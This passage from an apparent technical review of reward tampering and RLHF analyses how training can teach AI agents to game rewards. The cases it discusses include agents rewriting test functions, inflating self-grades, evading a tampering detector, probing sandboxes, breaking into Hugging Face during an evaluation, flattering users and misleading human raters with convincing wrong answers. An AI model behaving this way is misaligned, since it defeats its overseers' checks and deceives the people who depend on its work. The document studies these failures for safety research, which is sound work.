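4. A supervisor judges how good k would have been in state s. The agent receives this approval, δ(s, k), plus any corruption c that a has caused.
5. The update changes the probability of k in proportion to the feedback received. It does not use that feedback to reinforce a.

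Approval is meant to cover an action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximises it one step at a time. If the corruption adds the same amount whatever the query, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because the agent drew a and k independently. This product is zero because a policy's probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π zero. The rest is the update the agent would have received from honest feedback.

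Suppose the agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. If the feedback concerns the action taken, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the agent asks for feedback on a separately chosen action, and tampers half the time. Queries about working then receive 6 on average, and queries about tampering receive 5. This difference of 1 remains however often the agent tampers. But the bonus adds noise, with a standard deviation of 5 in this case, so detecting the difference takes many samples.

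Uesato and colleagues admit that this condition is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. Suppose the agent tampers with probability p, and tampering adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering. Queries about tampering then receive 10p on average, and queries about work receive 1, so training pushes against tampering when p is below 10% and towards it when p is above 10%. This fits the researchers' suggestion that some protection may remain while such actions are rare. If tampering instead replaces all feedback with a constant, the agent can learn nothing from that feedback.

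### What decoupling did in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
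|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

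The last row shows that agents disturb blocks in about 6% of episodes even when they gain nothing by it. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same level. Most of the drop from 78% came from one-step approval, and decoupling reduced the tampering that remained. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they did not go looking for one.

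The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the simulated supervisor was far better informed than a human would usually be. Training took roughly 100 million steps, and each result is an average of only two runs. Human supervisors would also have to judge actions the agent never took, which can be harder than judging results.

The detector's failure may be more relevant to current practice. In a separate check, it flagged 98% of episodes from an ordinary agent that tampered. But when the researchers trained an agent with the detector's penalty, the agent learned to tamper without triggering the detector, and did so in 46% of episodes.

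MONA also relies on an overseer's approval and optimises one step at a time, but without this kind of decoupling. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as trading multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address. Decoupled approval is meant to deal with tampering that increases reward within a single step.

### A 2024 experiment on learning to tamper

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether language models that learn mild forms of cheating go on to worse ones. They trained models on a sequence of tasks that began with flattering a user's political views and progressed to falsifying a checklist. The last task, which they used only for testing, let a model edit the code that computed its reward, and some models did so.

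In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the sequence with GPT-4o-mini, replacing the political questions with philosophical ones. They collected attempts, kept those with a high enough reward and fine-tuned the model on them. With one attempt at a time, the model never edited its reward function in the final task, and two of the three runs ended early because too few attempts succeeded. They then let the model see its reward and reflect on it over up to five attempts while they gathered training data. In two of three runs, the resulting model edited its reward function on a first attempt, though rarely.

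Reflection also had an effect without fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts at one of the tasks, but did so in 2% of runs with repeated reflection. The rate reached 97% for other models. But neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini ever edited the reward function without fine-tuning.

These experiments show that tampering can develop from milder habits, but they provide little evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary training. A model could earn a high reward in these tasks only by cheating, so every example the researchers kept involved cheating. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that such examples would probably be a small fraction of a realistic training set, and that their experiments were too small to support conclusions about commercial training.

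### Evidence from more recent agents

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to tamper with its evaluator when the model is able to edit it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model write access to its evaluator without prompting it to cheat. During training, the model rewrote the test function so that the function no longer checked whether solutions were correct. The paper stresses that real coding systems don't usually grant this access, and that restricting permissions is generally simpler than the fix it proposes, which works on the model's internal representations.

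*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models graded their own work by the same process in every condition, and only the link between the grades and the reward changed. The models inflated their grades when the grades controlled the reward.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from four companies tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but learned mainly from examples instead of reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. These rates cover six kinds of exploit, only one of which is tampering with the evaluation.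 Others include reading leaked answers and inventing intermediate results. Restricting what agents could reach reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, as the calculation with passing attempts would suggest.

Agents also test the limits of their environments during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that agents interfered with the system that ran their sessions. Each attempt ended the agent's session, and the paper reports finding no case in which an agent obtained credentials. If a broken environment returns a grade of zero, training treats the zero as a real result, so even a failed attempt can distort the reward.

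*IQuest-Q1* (2026) prepares environments to prevent leaks, blocks forbidden actions while agents work, and audits the records afterwards. It excludes confirmed cheating from training, so those attempts earn no reward. But attempts that the audit misses still receive their full reward, and training can favour them for the same reason that Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to get past its detector.

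In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked rather than in stealing answers. Because this was an evaluation, not a training run, that interest probably came from earlier training, though the incident alone isn't enough to identify which part. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Everitt and colleagues studied incentives for a similar reason. They expected sufficiently capable agents to find ways around most defences.

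## Repeated rounds of fresh human ratings

If a frozen reward model overrates an answer, it will keep doing so however often the policy exploits the mistake. Developers therefore ask human raters to label the trained policy's outputs, then fit a new reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production systems rarely run the pipeline only once, because developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Repeating the process lets raters correct errors that the policy has exploited, but it also lets the policy's outputs influence the next reward model.

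### Two rounds, step by step

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a round that continues where the usual pipeline stops. After training a policy π₁ against a reward model r₁, developers sample pairs of answers from π₁, and human raters mark the better answer in each pair. The second round starts with a reward model r₂ trained on the old and new labels together. The graph for two rounds is

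old labels → r₁ → scores of π₁'s outputs → updates of π₁

π₁'s outputs → raters' judgments → new labels → r₂ → scores of π₂'s outputs → updates of π₂

The second line contains two paths that a single run lacks, one from the policy's outputs to the raters' judgments and one from those outputs to the next scoring rule. Reading many of π₁'s outputs might also change the raters' standards, which would add a third path.

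The reward model is still frozen within each round. While π₁ trains, only r₁ scores its outputs, and the raters see those outputs after π₁'s updates have ended. No path runs from r₂ to the scores that π₁ received, so by the graphical criterion π₁ has no instrumental control incentive on r₂. The formula for the optimal policy also holds in each round, with that round's reward model as r.

Over several rounds, training can reinforce whatever raters favour, even though no update rewards π₁ for persuading them. If raters like some feature of π₁'s answers, their labels raise that feature's score under r₂, and training makes it more common in π₂, one round later. This happens with convincing wrong answers as well as correct ones. It doesn't work the same way for an output that changes a rater's standards, because that output affects the labels on many other answers and the data don't link those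 labels back to it.

### Correcting an error by relabelling

In the example with four answers, r₁ wrongly scored C, the string that no person would write, two points above B. With β = 0.5, C grew from 1% of outputs to about 25%. Suppose raters now compare π₁'s answers and prefer C to B only 20% of the time. Odds of 0.2 to 0.8 correspond to a reward gap of ln 0.25, or about −1.39. If r₂ learns this gap, the formula multiplies C's probability under the reference policy by e^(−1.39/0.5), or one sixteenth.

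| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 48% | 1% | 1% |
| Round 1, with C two points above B | 52.1% | 22.2% | 25.3% | 0.5% |
| Round 2, with C 1.39 points below B | 69.6% | 29.7% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

Exploiting the error also makes it easier to find. About 10 of 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would compare C with B, versus about 112 of 1,000 pairs from π₁. With 112 comparisons, the observed share of votes for C has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even if chance pushed that share up to 28%, C would end up below 0.1% of outputs. Ten comparisons might have been enough to catch this particular error, but if the reference policy wrote C only once in a million answers, raters would almost never see it until a policy had learned to exploit the error.

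The correction arrives only after a full round, and anyone using π₁ in the meantime gets C a quarter of the time. It covers only errors that the policy has reached, so r₂ may overrate some other string that neither policy has written yet, and π₂ may start producing it. Developers also need to keep the old labels, because C is so rare in π₂'s outputs that a third reward model trained only on round-two labels would have almost no evidence against it. Relabelling can't remove an error that the raters share.

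### What fresh labels achieved in three early systems

The best evidence that people need to keep labelling new behaviour as the policy changes comes from agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on a predicted reward while people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and the reward predictor trained on all the comparisons so far. Contractors made 700 comparisons for a typical robot task and 5,500 for a game, which took them between half an hour and five hours. The rate of comparisons halved each time the number of training steps doubled.

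This system had no separate rounds, so the scoring rule changed while the policy was training. Each update still used the predictor's current scores and gave the agent no credit for its effect on later predictors. But if people liked a behaviour, their labels could raise its predicted reward and so reinforce it further, all within one run. Everitt and colleagues warned that the single-decision test can mislead in this situation, because a second mechanism adapts alongside the policy.

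To test whether fresh labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents with comparisons gathered only at the start. The agents' behaviour moved away from the labelled clips, and the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that human feedback needs to be given throughout reinforcement learning instead of all at once.

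In that comparison, a program rather than a person labelled the clips by checking which one earned more of the game's true reward, so the agent could not have misled or tired its rater. The experiment is therefore clean evidence that labelling current behaviour helps, but it did not test whether people's judgments would stay reliable under the same conditions.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models before Anthropic's work on constitutions. They suspected that reward models become unreliable at high scores because few of the labelled answers score that high. To test this, they trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and trained a policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples,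 after which the one used to train the policy gave it higher scores.

The researchers collected helpfulness labels in three stages. The first 44,000 comparisons were between answers from a model that had not yet had preference training. The next 52,000 involved answers that an early reward model had picked, usually as the best of 16 samples. The last 22,000 involved answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

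A controlled comparison then held the amount of data and the training settings fixed. One policy was trained on the 44,000 first-stage comparisons, and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, a result that neither more data nor different training settings can explain. But a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of labels on the weekly policies.

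As the answers improved, they became harder to rank. The final reward model predicted the preferred answer in 74% of first-stage test pairs, 70% of second-stage pairs and 67% of pairs from the weekly policies. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, and Bai and colleagues worried that this would give raters less variety to compare. They partly addressed this problem by deploying several versions of the policy at once.

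*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger effort at Meta, which collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta collected new comparisons before each round because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy's answers change. It also checked its reward model against a more general one trained on public data. The two had not diverged, and Meta suggested that repeated updates might be the reason.

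That is only a hypothesis, because each new version also used more data and the developers changed the training method along the way. GPT-4 preferred the last version's answers to ChatGPT's more than 60% of the time. In a separate human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied another 31.5%. The whole programme worked, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from relabelling.

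*Llama 2* also describes a more direct way for one policy to influence the next. Up to the fourth version, the developers sampled several answers per prompt from the latest policy, kept the one that the reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it. The third version learned only from the second version's samples and got worse at writing rhyming lines. The developers addressed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. In such a pipeline, π₁'s outputs can influence π₂ as training examples even if no human rater has read them.

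These routes matter because the weights may not carry over between rounds. Bai and colleagues trained a new model in every round, and the Llama 2 developers started each version from the base model. In these cases, a habit of π₁ could reach π₂ only through the labels or the reused outputs. If a developer instead continues training the same weights, π₂ could also inherit the habit through them.

### Rounds that include users

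*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, the team gathered conversations with the current model, had annotators compare replies, retrained the reward models and trained the next policy on recent prompts. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal. Other models predicted user behavior, such as whether a user would reply within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up, and the team used those two predictions to help select examples for fine-tuning.

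Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the share of users who engaged (breadth) and how much those users engaged (depth). With the exception, version 12, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored its reply higher than the previous version's, was 70.7% on prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had over-optimised the reward model. They began to treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and later versions improved engagement again.

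Repeated rounds don't prevent over-optimisation within a round, but they give developers a chance to notice it before the next one if they have a measure the policy did not train on. The threshold is only a rule of thumb because it is based on so few releases. The later versions also had fresh data, so it's unclear how much the threshold itself helped.

The releases also form an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied. Reinforcement learning scored single replies to fixed conversation histories, but Nie and colleagues also tested every new version on a random group of users for a week. They switched to a variant of GRPO because it produced more engagement in these tests. If a version made people more likely to come back on the fourth day, its test result would improve, although no gradient update could reward that effect. With so few versions to choose from, this selection is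 weak. It is still a concern because developers are selecting on a measure that includes changes in users' habits.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

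OpenAI does not specify which model's answers the users had rated. If they rated an earlier model, the updated one learned from their preference for agreement but had not influenced their ratings. Its influence is clearer in testing, where a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Their response persuaded OpenAI to release it, even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Another round of ratings from the same group might well have favoured the sycophantic model again. OpenAI recognised the problem only after the full release, while monitoring wider use and feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

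### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In these systems, people can correct the reward because the policy's outputs affect what the systems learn about the reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when this dependence becomes a problem for agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent does not know which environment μ it is in and has a prior ξ over the possible environments.

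The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the reward function and the history only provides evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), summed over environments μ

Being unriggable is a weaker condition. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

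Σ P(h | h′, π, ξ) · e(h), summed over complete histories h

is the same for every policy π, whatever partial history h′ has already happened. In other words, the agent cannot shift the expected result of its learning. If it can, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, and the doctor function gives 1 for becoming a doctor. The same procedure can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

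| Belief about the parents' answers | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Either choice gives even odds, but if the parents disagree, the choice settles the career |
| The mother will choose banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks its reward function by picking a parent |

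In the last case the child asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her reduced its reward by 1 point under both functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 it would get from asking its father. It would accept less reward under both functions in order to end up with the easier one. In a small simulation, an agent with two parents who would both choose doctor avoided asking either. It stayed formally undecided and collected the banker's money, which gave it an apparent reward of 4.9 and a true reward of −0.1.

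Unriggability does not guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to earn reward if the other side wins. Whether or not it does this, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

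DPO on stored labels is uninfluenceable, and so is a single run against a frozen reward model, even the reward model that overrates C.

Repeated rounds fail both tests, even if the raters are honest and their standards never change. If π₁ writes C, raters see it and r₂ scores it 1.39 below B, but if π₁ never writes C, r₂ may still score it 2 above B. The expected scoring rule therefore depends on the policy, which makes the process riggable. A learner with accurate uncertainty about C would avoid this problem, because its estimate before seeing the labels would equal the average of its possible estimates afterwards. Ordinary reward models lack this property and can be confidently wrong about answers nobody has labelled.

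Riggability only becomes a danger if something optimises across rounds. Suppose a policy optimised its total score over both rounds of the example. Exploiting C immediately would give it an average of 0.72 in the first round and 0.28 in the second, after the correction, for a total of 1.00. Avoiding C at first and exploiting it later would give the same total. The policy would score higher only if it wrote C during training and withheld it from the answers that raters see, which would give it 0.72 in both rounds. As with exploration hacking, ordinary updates do not reward this strategy.

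Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. They also say that human involvement makes it possible to correct a bad reward function when an agent finds an exploit. Here the same arrow makes both rigging and correction possible, because it carries the raters' dislike of C into r₂ and could also carry a mistaken liking for some other answer.

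Their remedy, taken from the work on reward tampering, is a counterfactual reward function, the one the agent would have learned if a fixed policy had been acting. For a language model, this could mean collecting labels only on the reference policy's outputs. Raters would then see C against B in 10 pairs out of 1,000 instead of 112, and would hardly ever see rarer exploits. That seems a poor trade while raters can recognise the errors, and a better one once the policy has become good at misleading them.

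### Judgments of one answer and lasting standards

When raters misjudge a single answer, better-informed raters can correct the reward model in a later round. A change in raters' standards is harder to undo because it affects the new labels too, and it may also affect the evaluation. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers both to label answers and to judge the finished policies, so if those workers had gradually come to like the models' style, the later policies would have looked better for that reason alone.

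Such a drift could occur without any policy having an incentive to cause it. Suppose that seeing many confident answers makes raters like confidence slightly more, which adds 0.1 to the reward for a confident answer in each round. With β at 0.5 and the same reference policy throughout, the odds of a confident answer would rise by 22% per round. After five rounds they would be 2.7 times as high. Raters would then see more confident answers, which could strengthen the effect on them.

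The evidence that this happens is weak. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers' ratings of some of their simpler models were closer together than in an earlier study. One explanation they offer is that the workers' expectations had changed, because the workers had mostly been talking to better models in the meantime. But the researchers had also changed how the models sampled text, which they consider the main difference, and the group of workers may have changed too. They did not test these explanations separately.

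*Llama 2* reports that over 14 weekly batches, annotators became more familiar with the task and increasingly rated the two answers as nearly equal. They may have become more demanding. It could equally be that their standards stayed the same and the answers became closer in quality as the models improved. The pattern Bai and colleagues found in their reward model's accuracy fits this simpler explanation.

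Ordinary disagreement between raters would also make small shifts hard to detect. In Bai and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Annotators in the Llama 2 human evaluation had agreement scores between 0.37 and 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Developers could test for drift by including the same fixed pairs of answers in every batch. If experienced raters' choices on those pairs shifted steadily in one direction while new raters' choices did not, improvements in the models could not be the cause. The experienced raters might still have become better at the task, so experts would need to check the answers in some of the pairs. A growing preference for the wrong answer in those pairs would be much better evidence of drift than anything in the weekly ratings.

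## Human raters who are misled, with and without a path to them

When an answer fools raters, they confirm the mistake in their fresh labels instead of correcting it. This happened in a 2017 robotics experiment, where people rated the agent's behaviour during training. In a 2024 experiment with language models, no human rated the policy's outputs until training ended, and the models still became better at misleading people.

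### A gripper that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure of the system that Christiano and colleagues built together with DeepMind. The researchers wanted a robot to grasp items, but it learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The graph has a path from the behaviour to the raters and back:

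behaviour → video clip → rater's judgment → label → reward predictor → later scores

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* points out that people can spot and correct undesired behaviour in such a loop. But they can do this only if the clip shows what is wrong. Here the loop passed on the raters' mistake instead of a correction.

Christiano and colleagues report that people gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the predictor supplied nearly all the reward. The robot tried a pose that looked right from the camera's position, raters approved it, and the predictor learned to score such poses highly. The robot ended up deceiving the raters, though no update rewarded deception itself and the robot did not need any internal representation of a rater.

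OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The lines changed only what the raters could see and left the path to the raters intact. The gripper is a single example with no reported frequency, so it shows that such behaviour can arise but not how often.

### Models that nobody rated until training was over

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes language models better at convincing people of wrong answers. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on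 average.

The researchers trained three policies with PPO, each on a different reward. Two were for QuALITY and used reward models, one trained on people's earlier verdicts on arguments written by humans or GPT-4, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. The third was for programming and earned its reward when a solution passed the two simplest tests. The researchers based this reward on their evaluators' habits, after finding that the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. None of the three rewards depended on how anyone judged the policy during training.

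Evaluators compared the models from before and after reinforcement learning only when training had finished, using 250 questions per task. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which model had produced an output, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

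| Reward during training | Approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from verdicts on QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, measured on questions that both models got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the runs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the Chatbot Arena run. With two possible answers, the evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

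Laziness does not explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes for both QuALITY models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less. Most of the effect must therefore have come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

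The QuALITY models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence more convincingly and to stop contradicting themselves. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The policy had never encountered the evaluator's tests, but it had learned to pass simple tests like the ones evaluators wrote.

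The graph runs in one direction:

earlier judgments and habits → reward → policy → outputs → evaluators' judgments

A policy can therefore become better at misleading people without any path to them during training, because outputs that convince them already earn more reward. Optimising the two-test reward was closer to optimising for the evaluators' approval than for working programs. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and the evaluators' verdicts.

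Stored preferences can contain the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check an answer to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this check because it is expensive.

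### Missing text in the reading task

The best-known demonstration of this effect has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found that its code cut the QuALITY passages to a small fraction of their length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. In the replication, the trained policies chose the same letter in about 98% of their answers. The policies usually couldn't work out which answer was right, and the reward models couldn't check, so the policies could increase their reward mainly by sounding more convincing.

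Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena run, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required a model with a longer context, so they used the newer Llama 3.1, and they also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so that pattern depended on more than the missing text.

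They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun training with the other QuALITY reward model. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They ran no corrected training for that task, so its results remain open to question, though less so than the QuALITY results.

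Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That fairly describes someone with three minutes and a long passage. But their paper presents the setup as standard practice and does not mention the missing text, which a developer would fix after noticing it. The QuALITY results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training misleads people.

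They are better evidence about causes. A policy trained on a reward that could not detect its errors misled the evaluators even though they had the passage. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and they note that this has happened in production systems trained on user feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when the model responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

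### Whether this counts as an incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use causal diagrams to find the points that need extra protection. By the graphical criterion, the policies that Wen and colleagues trained had no incentive to influence their evaluators, because the evaluators gave their verdicts after the last update. Cancelling the evaluation would not have changed the policies' weights, so shielding the evaluators from the policies during training would have given no protection.

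One argument for still calling it an incentive is that the reward was a substitute for human approval. If a reward model copied human judgment perfectly, including its mistakes, a policy trained against the copy would write the same outputs as one trained on live ratings, so it would be odd to say that only the second had an incentive to persuade people. Wen and colleagues also point out that companies use crowdsourced ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models. If developers use such ratings to choose between training methods, there is a path after all, because outputs that persuade raters can affect which method is chosen.

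The term "incentivized side-effects," from a 2022 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, fits the experiment better than either answer. It refers to systematic changes that training can cause in part of the world without any incentive to control it, if that part carries information about the reward. Here, the features that earned a high reward were largely those that convinced evaluators. People reading the outputs are misled whichever definition is used, but the strict definition is still more useful for choosing a remedy because it places the problem in the reward rather than in contact between the model and its raters.

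A live path to raters matters in practice because the policy can learn new ways to mislead them during training. The gripper's pose misled raters only because of where the camera was, and labels on other behaviour might never have rewarded it. A fixed reward gains no new weaknesses, but the programming results suggest that what a policy learns from it can carry over to unseen tests.

A model can mislead raters without knowing that it is wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect their model's faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance, although a similar probe had detected faulty programs from a deliberately backdoored model almost perfectly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats a result like this as a failure to transfer between tasks, not as proof that the model has no internal signal of the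 error. In the QuALITY runs, the text the policy received usually didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer, so the policy was probably bluffing more often than lying.

### How a convincing wrong answer spreads

Suppose raters prefer D, the wrong but convincing answer, to A, the correct one, 70% of the time. As before, they prefer A to B 60% of the time and C to B 20% of the time, and β is 0.5. After each round, the developers make the trained policy the new reference policy and collect fresh ratings from raters who judge in the same way as the previous ones. The reward gap between D and A is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so each round multiplies the odds of D against A by (0.7/0.3)², about 5.4.

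| Policy | A (correct) | B | D | Average reward, with B at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 50% | 48% | 1% | 0.20 |
| After round 1 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 0.35 |
| After round 2 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.64 |
| After round 3 | 23% | 2% | 75% | 1.03 |

The average reward rises in every round, so developers who track approval would see steady progress. Even accuracy improves at first, because A gains on B faster than D takes over. Accuracy falls below its starting level only in the third round.

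D grows over the extra rounds here only because moving the reference policy weakens the penalty, not because the ratings are fresh. With the same rewards each time, three rounds multiply an answer's weight by exp(3r/β). A single run against a frozen reward model would have the same effect with β at about 0.17. If the developers kept the original reference policy throughout, D would stay at 7% however many rounds they ran. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise traces a drift in behaviour to a tilt in the reward that comes from the preference data.

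*The Policy Cliff* interprets the results of Wen and colleagues as a sudden leap to a persuasive style, but the table suggests that the change could have been gradual. D grows smoothly under the formula, yet anyone who measured only the first and last policies would see a switch from mostly honest answers to mostly misleading ones. Wen and colleagues collected human verdicts only before and after training, so those verdicts can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

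The choice of reference policy also affects how quickly developers can repair the damage. Suppose that after round three they find better raters, who prefer D to A only 20% of the time. In the next round, D falls from 75% to about 16% if they use the round-three policy as the reference, and to about 0.1% if they return to the original one.

### Expertise, time and information

Better raters slow the spread of D, but D becomes less common relative to A only if the raters prefer A more than half the time. If training the raters lowers their preference for D from 70% to 55%, the odds of D against A still grow by a factor of about 1.5 per round.

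It is unclear how much expertise would help. Wen and colleagues started with 45 candidates for QuALITY and 20 for programming, gave them practice tasks, and dismissed those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. The people who remained were competent but still accepted many wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so their results are little evidence of how real specialists would do.

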